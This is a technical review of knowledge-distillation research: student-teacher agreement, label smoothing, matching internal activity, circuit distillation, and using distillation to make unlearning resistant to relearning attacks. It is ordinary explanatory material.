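In the experiments so far, the teacher and student were both conventional neural networks. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distilled such networks into students made of logic gates. The student first turns measurements into yes/no conditions, such as whether a blood value is above 40.6. Each gate combines two yes/no signals with an operation such as AND or OR. The last layer counts the active gates connected to each class, and the student outputs the class with the highest count.

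Ordinary training relies on measuring how a small change in a weight affects the loss, but a gate's output jumps between 0 and 1. Suh and Jha therefore replaced each gate during training with a weighted mixture of possible operations, which can produce values in between, and treated the wiring similarly. They alternated between adjusting the operations and the connections, then fixed each gate to one operation and each connection to one wire. The loss combined the usual teacher and label terms.

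The experiments used 20 classification tasks on tabular data, many of them medical. Scores are accuracy computed for each class and then averaged, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Task | Teacher | Logic network without a teacher | Best distilled logic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| Heart | 83.8 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Eye movements | 56.7 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Diabetes | 94.9 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
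| Letter | 97.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Stroke | 94.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 |

The last column overstates the benefit of distillation, because it shows the highest test score from the four versions of the method that Suh and Jha tried. The best version for each task beat the undistilled network on 17 of the 20 tasks, but each version alone did so on only 9 to 11.

The best student on Liver closed most of the gap to its teacher while using about 4,600 basic logic operations per decision, compared with the teacher's 8.4 million. It has no layers of weighted sums, so it could not have copied the teacher's encoding. On Letter, by contrast, a teacher's better outputs did little for a student that may have been unable to represent them.

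A developer can start with a teacher that nobody understands and train a student whose decisions people can trace. In a student model for hepatitis C, for example, Suh and Jha traced a patient's classification back to three blood measurements, which gave "disease" a count of 8 and "healthy" a count of 7.

### Accuracy without agreement

A student can be highly accurate without reproducing its teacher's function. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured agreement, the share of test inputs for which student and teacher give the same top answer.

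The first experiment used an easy case, a teacher that had trained on only 200 MNIST digits and got about 15% of the test images wrong. Given a large enough transfer set, a student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, which means it copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes as well as its skill.

Stanton and colleagues also tested a larger network on CIFAR-100. The student and teacher again had the same design, and the transfer set included generated images, but agreement between the two stayed below 80%. More images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With a small transfer set, the student was more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, but agreement was still far from complete.

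Even 80% agreement overstates how much these students copied. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a separate teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

The students had enough capacity to match their teachers, since the teacher's own weights would have given a perfect match. But training did not produce one, even on the images in the transfer set. In one experiment with a smaller network, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% from the teacher, training still converged to a poor match, but with 37.5%, agreement rose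 to nearly 100%. Starting from the teacher's untrained weights did not change agreement.

These students acquired capabilities similar to their teachers' but had a different pattern of errors. If knowledge is a mapping from inputs to outputs, as Hinton and colleagues proposed, the students did not acquire their teachers' knowledge. This weakens the idea that distillation copies whatever the teacher knows, but claim (a) still holds for capabilities measured by accuracy.

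Later work partly revised the finding. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues trained students on only a fraction of their teachers' training data. Across the fractions they tested, the students that gained most from distillation also tended to agree most with their teachers, though never completely. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between student-teacher agreement and student performance.

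A student can also take on a teacher's behavior without becoming more accurate. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) describes students that scored no higher than a network trained without a teacher. Images altered to fool the teacher still fooled these students more often than they fooled that network.

### Soft targets as a smoother training signal

A student that improves without closely matching its teacher may be benefiting from something other than the teacher's knowledge, such as the effect of label smoothing. Label smoothing replaces a hard target with one that gives, say, 0.9 to the correct label and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the others. It needs no teacher and contains no information about which classes resemble each other, but it can reduce overfitting by discouraging overconfident predictions. Soft targets have the same effect, so part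 of distillation's benefit might come from smoothing.

Fang and colleagues treat smoothing and information about class similarities as complementary explanations. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) provided some early evidence for both by training students that received a teacher signal only through the wrong labels. These students did better than students without a teacher but worse than students with the full soft targets.

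Differences in the teachers' training data explain an apparent conflict between recent experiments. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained their teachers on more data than their students. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. In their main experiments, the student had the same design and training data as the teacher. As a control, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which amounts to label smoothing. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best of three weightings for the last two rows.

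| Task and student's data | Labels only | Smoothed labels | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% of teacher's data | 35.4 | 35.7 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100, all of teacher's data | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, all of teacher's data | 64.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| Spoken commands, all of teacher's data | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 |

When the teacher had trained on ten times as many images as the student, its outputs carried information that the student could not get from its own labels, and label smoothing could not replace it. When both had trained on the same data, the teacher's outputs added little, and smoothing sometimes worked better than distillation. *Label Smoothing in Disguise?* (2026) reports a similar result for generating text in Bangla, also with teachers and students trained on the same data. A single smoothing constant reproduced most of distillation's benefit,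 and no form of distillation beat ordinary training that stopped before the model overfitted.

Equal probabilities, however, help only when they have a small weight in the loss. In the TinyImageNet experiment, giving them 90% of the weight cut accuracy to 40.0%, while accuracy was 64.2% with the same weight on the teacher's probabilities. Unlike equal probabilities, the teacher's probabilities still favor one answer over the others.

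Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that when students did come to agree more with their teachers, they copied mistakes disproportionately. In that experiment, distillation raised agreement by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on those it got right. This is partly expected, because two accurate models already agree on most of the images that one of them gets right. Still, a developer who increases the teacher's influence may also pass its errors on to the student.

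A smoother signal may also help explain why weak teachers can be useful. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. One teacher was smaller than the student and trained on less text, with 0.7 billion weights and 30 billion tokens. It raised the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.3% in relative terms, compared with the same model trained without a teacher. A teacher of the student's size, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised the score by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion weights and the same training raised it by only 2.8%. The differences are small, and Lu and Liu chose the best weighting for each teacher. Still, the largest teacher should have helped most if students simply acquired their teachers' abilities.

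### What this design can establish

When a student also trains on labels, a high score doesn't show how much of its skill came from the teacher. An experimenter can compare the student with an identical one trained on smoothed labels, and check whether the student agrees with its own teacher more than with an unrelated one. A cleaner test makes the teacher the student's only source for the answers. The missing-3 and random-label experiments did this, so they are better evidence for claim (a) than a larger gain on an ordinary benchmark would be. In the missing-3 experiment, the student learned to recognize 3s without anyone having to read the teacher's encoding.

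Those experiments used small networks and gave the students full output probabilities, which owners of commercial models rarely release. They also began with a teacher that already had the skill, so claim (b) needs evidence about how such teachers come to exist. None of the experimenters knew how the teacher encoded the skill, so their results cannot test claim (c), that knowing this would not have helped them build a better student.

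## Experiments that compare copying outputs with copying internal activity

In the missing-3 and random-label experiments, the students learned a skill from their teachers' outputs. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train a student to reproduce the teacher's internal activity, and can then compare the two training signals directly. Sang-Il Han made this comparison with language models in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*.

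### Comparing activity in different coordinates

Rotation can make equivalent networks look different when their activity is compared number by number, so Han used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model relates inputs to one another. An experimenter runs the same texts through both models and, for each model, makes a table with a score for every pair of texts. To get each score, they multiply the model's lists of activity for the two texts number by number and add up the products. CKA measures how well the two tables match.

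Suppose two texts produce the activity (1, 2) and (3, 1) in one model. Their score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. A second model with the same activity rotated by 90 degrees has (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 5. If A and B are the two tables, after a correction that removes the average activity, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² · Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of texts. The result is 1 when the tables are the same up to an overall scale and 0 when they have nothing in common.

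### A language model with its layers reset

In Han's main experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-0.5B. The student was a copy of it with new random weights in all 24 decoder layers, which do the processing between the input tokens and the logits. The student kept only the table that Qwen2.5-0.5B uses both to turn tokens into lists of numbers and to turn its last list into logits.

Han then retrained the student to match the teacher's internal geometry (measured by CKA), its output probabilities, or both. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50.

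| What the student matched | CKA with the teacher | Same top next token as the teacher | Perplexity relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.999 | about 0% | about 3,000,000 times |
| Outputs | 0.894 | 99% | 1.02 times |
| Both | 0.992 | 92% | 1.07 times |

The student whose internal geometry almost perfectly matched the teacher's was useless as a language model, while the student trained on outputs recovered nearly all of the teacher's next-token predictions. The output-trained student's CKA of 0.894 overstates how much it came to resemble the teacher internally, because partly damaged students scored about 0.90 before any retraining.

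Geometry matching failed partly because of its loss. Rotating the student's activity does not change CKA, but the output weights that produce the logits work with only one rotation. The geometry-trained student may therefore have held useful information in coordinates that its output weights could not use. Training new output weights on top of the finished layers would show how much useful information those layers held.

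The two losses also used different amounts of information, because Han matched geometry only at the last token of each text but matched outputs at every token. Matching outputs at the last token alone failed too, leaving the student's perplexity more than 700 times the teacher's. A geometry loss that covered every token might do better than the one in the table.

Another limit is that the student was a damaged copy of its teacher, with the same architecture and token table. Han describes these runs as restoration rather than ordinary distillation. Outputs were enough to retrain the missing layers, but the task might be harder for a student built independently.

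Han got similar results with larger models after resetting some of their middle layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has separate output weights. Training on both outputs and geometry brought its perplexity down to 2.3 times the teacher's when those weights were frozen, and to 1.2 times when Han trained them too.

### Text outside the transfer set

The students recovered their teachers' abilities only on the kinds of text they trained on. Han tested each student on text from the same domain as its transfer set and on text from a different one. After training on one domain, the student whose layers had all been reset had a perplexity on the other domain about 10,000 times the teacher's. Adding text from the second domain to the transfer set lowered that perplexity to about the teacher's level, and the student then chose the same next token as the teacher 84% of the time.

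Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a different model family, behaved the same way after some of its layers were reset. Its agreement with the teacher on the second domain was 12% without such text in the transfer set and 92% with it.

Hinton and colleagues' student could recognize 3s even though its transfer set contained none, because other digits resemble them. How well a student handles inputs missing from its transfer set therefore depends on how much they have in common with the ones it trains on.

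### Transplanted layers

Han also tested whether similar geometry lets one model use another's layers. He disturbed some of the layers in copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then transplanted those layers into fresh copies. He counted a transplant as a success if the resulting model's perplexity was less than twice the original's.

Of 135 transplants, 64% succeeded. CKA where the transplanted block joined the rest of the model ranged from 0.31 to 1.00 and predicted the outcome fairly well. When one success and one failure were chosen at random, the success had the higher CKA about 79% of the time. Transplants with low CKA almost always failed.

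However, transplants of layers 20 and 21 failed despite a CKA of about 1.00. Han attributes this to the layers' position near the output, where small mismatches can greatly change the logits. All the donors were altered copies of the receiving model, so the experiment does not show whether layers from independently trained models would fit.

### Teachers and students of different widths

Han damaged the middle layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it on the outputs of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smaller model then agreed with the larger one on the next token about 98% of the time, although the two had no common internal coordinates. Each list of internal activity has 896 numbers in the smaller model and 1,536 in the larger. Adding a map between the two models' internal activity roughly doubled the training time without improving the result.

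This student still wrote poorly. Its sentences were grammatical, but its longer passages tended to become repetitive and include invented details. Han measured agreement by giving both models the same correct text before each prediction. When a model writes a passage, it has to continue from its own tokens, so an early difference affects every later prediction. If a student matched its teacher's choice 98% of the time, independently at each token, it would match 100 tokens in a row only about 13% of the time.

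Accumulating differences can't be the whole explanation, though. Han also gave both models text that the teacher had written and compared their probabilities for the next token. The KL divergence was still about 1.25, so for tokens drawn from the teacher's distribution, the teacher's probability was about 3.5 times the student's on a geometric average. The models' full probabilities differed greatly despite their high agreement on the most likely token.

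In a second test, Han used an undamaged student. The smaller Qwen model started with its ordinary pretrained weights and trained for 2,000 steps on encyclopedia text, with the larger Qwen model as its teacher.

| Training | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|
| None | 21.15 |
| Match internal activity | more than 1,000,000 |
| Match outputs | 20.77 |
| Match both | 20.94 |

Matching internal activity alone ruined a working model. The loss moved the student's activity into new coordinates but gave its output weights no signal to adjust to them. The test therefore rules out damage to the student as the cause of the failure. It is weaker evidence that copying outputs transfers ability, because the student already had most of its ability before distillation and improved by less than 2%.

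### Adding internal activity to output training

Methods that copy internal activity usually train on outputs or labels as well. FitNets, introduced in 2015, trains the student to match the activity of one of the teacher's middle layers, called a "hint". A small adapter, used only during training, compensates for any difference in width between the student's layer and the teacher's.

*A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (Balachandran and Prashant, 2026) compared a version of this method with output distillation alone. The two students in each pair had the same starting weights, teacher and training schedule. On CIFAR-100, adding the hint lowered accuracy in all 15 pairs, by an average of 1.18 percentage points for one family of students and 0.39 for another design, MobileNetV2.

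They also tested attention transfer, which trains the student to match the teacher on where in an image a layer's activity is strongest. It lowered accuracy by an average of 0.25 points in the first family and raised it by 0.62 points in MobileNetV2. In one student from the first family, attention transfer reduced the error in matching the teacher's map by a factor of about 32 on selected images. Students of that size were still 0.24 points less accurate on average than those trained to match outputs alone.

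These results don't rule out a better version of FitNets. Balachandran and Prashant trained on the hint and the outputs together, whereas the original method trains in two stages. The loss in accuracy also depended on the weight given to the hint. For their smallest student, a tenth of the usual weight reduced the loss from 0.95 points to 0.05, and ten times the usual weight increased it to 2.68.

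Copying outputs also worked better in a test of detecting unfamiliar encrypted network traffic. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports that a student trained to match the similarities between examples inside its teacher was no better at this task than a student trained without a teacher. Matching the same teacher's logits transferred substantially more of the ability, but had a drawback that matching similarities avoided. The weight used for matching similarities was not tuned, so tuning it might improve that method.

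### A training signal without an explanation

In *RAPID*, Swift and Psounis (2026) train a student model on its teacher's internal activity without knowing what that activity represents. They shorten the teacher's lists of activity to the student's width by multiplying them by a matrix of random +1s and −1s. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that such a matrix approximately preserves the distances between lists if the shorter lists are long enough. They then train the student to reproduce both the shortened lists and the teacher's outputs.

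Choosing the matrix takes no knowledge of which numbers encode grammar, arithmetic or anything else, and training with it does not provide that knowledge.

RAPID's measured benefit is that it leaves fewer parameters to train, because its random matrices stay fixed. When Swift and Psounis copied one kind of activity per layer, RAPID had 6.3% to 8.1% fewer trainable parameters than the usual learned adapters, and average benchmark scores stayed within 0.15 percentage points of those with learned adapters. When they copied several kinds, it had up to 21.1% fewer trainable parameters, but one student's average score was 1.67 points lower than with learned adapters.

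Both methods in this comparison copied internal activity as well as outputs, so the comparison does not show whether copying internal activity helped. The students were also weak, scoring between 24% and 32% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Small differences between such weak students are poor evidence of which method transfers more ability.

A low loss does not guarantee that the student has copied the teacher's activity. When Balachandran and Prashant tested an early version of their FitNets method, they froze the student and trained only the adapter. The loss still fell by 96%, because training had shrunk the adapter's output toward zero. They changed the loss to prevent this.

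### Using a known circuit

Partial understanding of a model can make its internal activity a better training signal. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) started from circuits, small sets of components that carry out a particular task. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one object-tracking task, the model is told that the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, and has to say what Box C contains. Earlier research had identified the heads responsible.

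The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the students were smaller Llama models. Wadhwa and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in both models, paired heads whose removal had similar effects on accuracy, and trained the student to raise the CKA of each pair. A second task tested whether the model could work out what a character in a story believes. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter student. Every training run in the table changed only the student's circuit heads.

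| Training | Object tracking | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Matched heads only | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments, as in Han's, internal matching alone did little or made the student worse. It helped when they combined it with the teacher's answers and paired the right components. In the smallest student, the trained heads also behaved more like the teacher's. The share of their attention on the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, but only to 0.44 after training on answers alone.

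These results are modest evidence against claim (c), that understanding an encoding gives people no power to create capabilities. Knowing which heads performed the task helped the researchers build a better student than matching whole layers did, though only by two or three percentage points. The method also requires that someone has already found the circuit and that the student can already do the task to some extent. Wadhwa and colleagues still recommend ordinary distillation for developers who want a generally capable small model.

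### Features inside teachers and students

Training on outputs can also make a student's internal activity more like its teacher's. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared 20 small networks trained on labels, 20 of the same design trained mostly on soft targets, and 20 larger teachers, all of which classified CIFAR-100 images. The researchers extracted the 50 main patterns of variation in each network's activity at the last layer before the logits. They grouped patterns that rose and fell together across networks and called each group a feature.

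The distilled students shared 170 features with the teachers, while small networks of the same design trained on labels shared 96. Soft targets are therefore the likely reason for the difference. These features are statistical patterns, and counting them does not show what any of them represents.

Kang and Kim also counted about 71 features per image for the networks trained on labels, 60 for the students and 59 for the teachers. They concluded that students learn to classify images with fewer, more useful features. But each network contributed at most 50 patterns, so a count of 71 must combine features from several networks. The students' lower count could mean that each student used fewer features, or that the 20 students had more features in common. Lanzillotta and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, distilled students starting from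 different random weights resembled one another more than networks trained on labels did.

The increased overlap is consistent with Han's finding that output training left CKA at 0.894. Kang and Kim examined only the last layer before the logits, where outputs constrain activity most directly, while Han averaged over all layers. Even in the last layer, a student can lose information its teacher has, as Nielsen and colleagues found with the birds' crest color.

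### Circuits that shrink and merge

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared individual components of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and DistilGPT2, a 6-layer student. Both models had to continue a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4 scattered through unrelated words. For each model, they measured how far the logit of the correct next number exceeded that of the last number given. They then switched off attention heads with similar roles in the two models and recorded how much this margin changed.

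| Role of the head | Change in GPT-2 | Change in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student kept these three roles but depended much more on a single head for each. It had no counterpart to a teacher head that detects repeated elements, and one of its layers did work that the teacher split between two. It also lacked a teacher component that wrongly pushed the answer toward the last number given. A student can therefore copy much of a teacher's behavior while organizing the work differently.

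The heavier dependence on single heads may come from DistilGPT2's smaller size rather than from distillation. DistilGPT2 has half as many layers as GPT-2, and a network of that size trained without a teacher might depend on single heads just as much.

Haskins and Adams also devised a score for how closely the important components of two models correspond. The GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 on the number task, although the models' margins differed by 2.20. BERT, another language model, and its student DistilBERT had margins only 0.88 apart but scored lower, at 0.89. Similar performance was therefore a poor indicator of similar internals. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77, so the score has a high baseline. A Llama pair whose student began as a pruned copy of its teacher had the highest scores, about 0.98.

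### New features or new uses for old ones

Studies of reasoning models disagree about whether distillation gives a student new features. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared distilled reasoning models with their base models using a crosscoder, a small network that learns one set of features for describing the activity of several models. They found features that only the distilled models had. One was linked to noticing and correcting a mistake, often after the word "wait", and another to checking an answer. The base models also had a feature for "wait", but strengthening it did not make them correct themselves more.

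In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student this way under three different teachers, compared its features before and after, and found no new ones. With each teacher, more than 98% of the frequently used features changed in activation frequency by less than 20%. Two of the teachers had features largely of their own (42 in one and 30 in the other), and the student acquired none of them.

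Distillation changed how the student used features it already shared with its teacher. With one teacher, the student came to activate a feature for the word "Wait" 35% less often, nearly matching the teacher, which activated it 34% less often than the original student did.

The two studies began with different students, which may explain the conflict. Baek and Tegmark compared distilled models with base models that rarely corrected themselves. Yu and colleagues started with a model that earlier distillation had already taught to reason. That earlier distillation could have produced features for self-correction that on-policy distillation then only adjusted. The choice of crosscoder may also contribute, since Yu and colleagues note that some designs can make shared features look specific to one model.

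Yu and colleagues also tested whether changes in the use of features affect performance. With another teacher, on-policy distillation raised a student's average score on three mathematics contests from 9.7% to 17.6%. Training the student on the teacher's own solutions before this stage raised the final score to 22.0%, again without adding features. The researchers then adjusted the features of the student that had skipped the extra training to imitate that training's effect, without changing the student's weights. Its accuracy rose close to that of the better student, but applying the same adjustments to shuffled features had no such effect. The researchers had to measure the adjustments in a student that had already received the extra training. The experiment therefore shows that people can use knowledge of an encoding to improve a model, but not that they could have designed the improvement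 without a trained example.

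## Experiments on knowledge a teacher has but does not show

If a student acquires abilities through its teacher's outputs, it should not acquire an ability that never affects those outputs. Researchers can test this because they know how to make a model stop showing something it has learned.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove some knowledge or ability from a model while keeping the rest, but often it only hides the ability. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, in which they train the unlearned model on a little of the unwanted material and measure how fast the ability comes back. An ability that is missing from a model's outputs but returns after a little further training is called a latent capability. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearned models still recover the ability quickly, and the reasons remain poorly understood.

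Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether latent capabilities pass to a student.

### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They wanted to remove its ability in Korean. They also trained a model of the same design on the English text alone, to use as the standard for a perfect removal.

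The main comparison had four steps:

1. They set up two students. One started with the weights of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.
2. They trained both students on English and Korean text to match the never-taught model's probabilities for every next token. The KL divergence fell almost to zero for both.
3. They then trained both students and the never-taught model on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the bilingual model had seen.
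4. They repeated this with ten learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and recorded the fastest recovery at each point.

The student that started with the bilingual weights relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started with random weights learned it about as slowly as the never-taught model.

The second student had already processed a great deal of Korean text in step 2, but it learned little Korean because it was trained to match the predictions of a model that didn't know Korean. The loss did not depend on which token actually came next.

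Models with about 300 million parameters gave the same result for arithmetic. The original model had learned all four operations, and the never-taught model had learned only addition and subtraction. After both students had been trained to match the never-taught model, the one that started with the original model's weights picked up multiplication and division much faster than the other student.

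The two students behaved almost identically before relearning, so models that behave alike can still differ in what they contain and in how easily further training changes their outputs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a similar case in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models trained in the same stages but in a different order made nearly identical predictions, then diverged under the same unlearning procedure.

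The student that relearned quickly had also trained for longer in total, because it went through ordinary training before step 2. Longer training alone might help a model learn a new language faster. Lee and colleagues' next experiment makes this explanation less likely, because it compared models trained for about the same number of steps.

### Students of unlearned teachers

A developer who wants to remove an ability usually has no never-taught model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned the original models with three standard methods and used the results as teachers:

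- **Gradient difference** raises the loss on the unwanted material and lowers it on the rest.
- **Maximum entropy** trains the model to give every token an equal probability when it reads the unwanted material.
- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** pushes the model's internal activity toward a random direction when it reads the unwanted material, and keeps that activity close to the original otherwise.

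Maximum entropy raised the bilingual model's perplexity on Korean from 32 to about 240,000, close to what it would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its perplexity on English rose only from 139 to 147.

Lee and colleagues then trained a student with random weights on each teacher's probabilities, using the original training text, including the Korean. With all three methods, and for both Korean and arithmetic, the student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model that had never been taught it. The student had copied its teacher's visible behavior but gained little of the knowledge that behavior did not show.

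This worked better with some teachers than others. RMU did worst on arithmetic, where its teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and had fallen from 87.5% to 61.5% on addition and subtraction. The maximum-entropy teacher scored 1.3% on multiplication and division and 79.5% on addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher's student relearned faster than the other students but more slowly than the RMU teacher.

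A teacher's replies can also reveal knowledge that its developer has not noticed. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models trained to unlearn invented facts. On the phrasings used in training, they seemed to match a model that had never been taught the facts. Tests with other phrasings showed that 77% to 87% of the models trained with loss-based methods retained them. If a transfer set contained those other phrasings, a student might learn the facts from the teacher's replies.

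The developer could keep Korean out of the student by identifying some Korean text, without knowing how the original model encoded the language. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 0.01% of the training data needs a label, whereas filtering the data before training requires labeling all of it.

### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues tried a cheaper version, called UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher. If θ is one of the teacher's weights and N is a random number of the kind used to start a new network, the student's weight is

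(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

The student is an exact copy when α is 0 and starts from scratch when α and β are both 1. In most of the experiments β was 0.1, so at α = 0.6 the student kept 40% of each weight, with a little noise added. It then trained on the teacher's outputs until it regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or had gone through the training data once.

More damage made the student slower to relearn, but repairing it took more compute. For Korean, α = 0.2 had a noticeable effect, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Shrinking the weights mattered much more than adding noise. At the strongest setting, a student trained with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much compute.

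The actual saving may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. That typically adds about a third to the compute when teacher and student are the same size, which would raise the range to roughly 80% to 107%, though UNDO would still need far fewer labels.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, explains this by the fact that a network's weights each support many behaviors at once. Unlearning that barely changes the weights therefore leaves most of the structure behind an ability in place, and relearning only has to reconnect it. On this view, damage to the weights is necessary for lasting removal but not sufficient. The author doubts that lasting removal is possible without much compute, "at least until we have truly sparse, fully interpretable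 models". If that is right, understanding how a model encodes its capabilities would let people remove them in a way they now cannot, but claim (c) is about creating capabilities.

Some evidence suggests that where unlearning changes a model's weights matters more than how much it changes them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearned models by how much unwanted knowledge they regained. How far unlearning had moved the weights predicted this only weakly (rank correlation −0.36). A score for whether the changes fell on weights used mainly for the unwanted material predicted it better (−0.78). Setting such weights to zero made models more resistant to relearning but also lowered their general performance.

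### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological weapons or cyberattacks. They used maximum entropy or RMU to make the model unlearn each subject, then shrank every weight by 25% and repaired the model by distillation. In all four combinations of subject and method, the repaired model resisted relearning better than the model that had only gone through unlearning.

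The repair was incomplete, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49%. Greater damage lowered the score further, to 37% after shrinking the weights by 35% and to 25%, no better than guessing, after shrinking them by 60%. Other unlearning methods balanced general knowledge and resistance to relearning about as well, so UNDO had no clear advantage here.

Lee and colleagues think they trained the damaged model too little, using 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original training. They may be right, but they have not tested this. Because the students in this experiment kept three quarters of each original weight, the evidence about students that start from random weights comes only from models with 100 million to 300 million parameters.

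### Hidden knowledge in other models

Later experiments on larger models also suggest that a model can retain knowledge its behavior doesn't show. Chen and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and facts about made-up people, and scored from 0 to 1 how readily a model reproduced the unwanted answers. After unlearning with RMU, the model scored 0.054, slightly below the 0.064 of a model that had never been taught those answers. They then trained both models on the same mixture of wanted and unwanted material. The score of the model that had gone through unlearning rose to 0.755, while that of the never-taught model rose only to 0.082.

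In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Removing medical tokens from the training text made a model about ten times as resistant to relearning medicine as a leading unlearning method did.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that were certain to contain hidden knowledge. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then made them unlearn some of those cities while keeping the lower layers frozen, so those layers still encoded the cities exactly as before. He then checked whether tests could distinguish these models from a model that was never taught the cities. On a scale where 0.5 means a test cannot tell them apart and 1 means it always can, tests of the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58, and tests of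 relearning scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

His relearning test isolates leftover knowledge better than Lee and colleagues' test does. He trained each model on facts about half of the invented people it had unlearned, then measured its recall of facts about the other half. One invented person's birth city gives no information about another's, so recall of the second half had to come from something already in the model. In Lee and colleagues' test, the model learned Korean from Korean text, so its speed reflected both leftover knowledge and how easily it could learn the language from scratch.

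Kaleem did find a sign of unlearning in the outputs. In every unlearned model, unlearning had pushed the probability of the correct city far below the never-taught model's. A test for this gap would probably miss Lee and colleagues' fast-relearning student, because that student was trained to match a never-taught model's probabilities.

### How far to trust relearning speed

Lee and colleagues base their conclusions almost entirely on relearning speed, and work from 2026 suggests that relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what a model contains.

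A model can be slow to relearn a subject because earlier training made the subject harder to learn, not only because the model lacks the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on web text after removing the most medical fifth of it. For some models, they also added a step after every 50 training steps that raised the loss on removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match a model trained on all the text. At a billion parameters, the model trained only with filtering needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one trained with the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

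This objection applies less to the comparison of two students with the same outputs. The slower student there imitated a model that nobody had trained against Korean, and it relearned at about the same pace as that model. The students of maximum-entropy teachers, however, had learned to give nearly equal probabilities to every token after Korean text, and some of their slowness may come from having to unlearn this.

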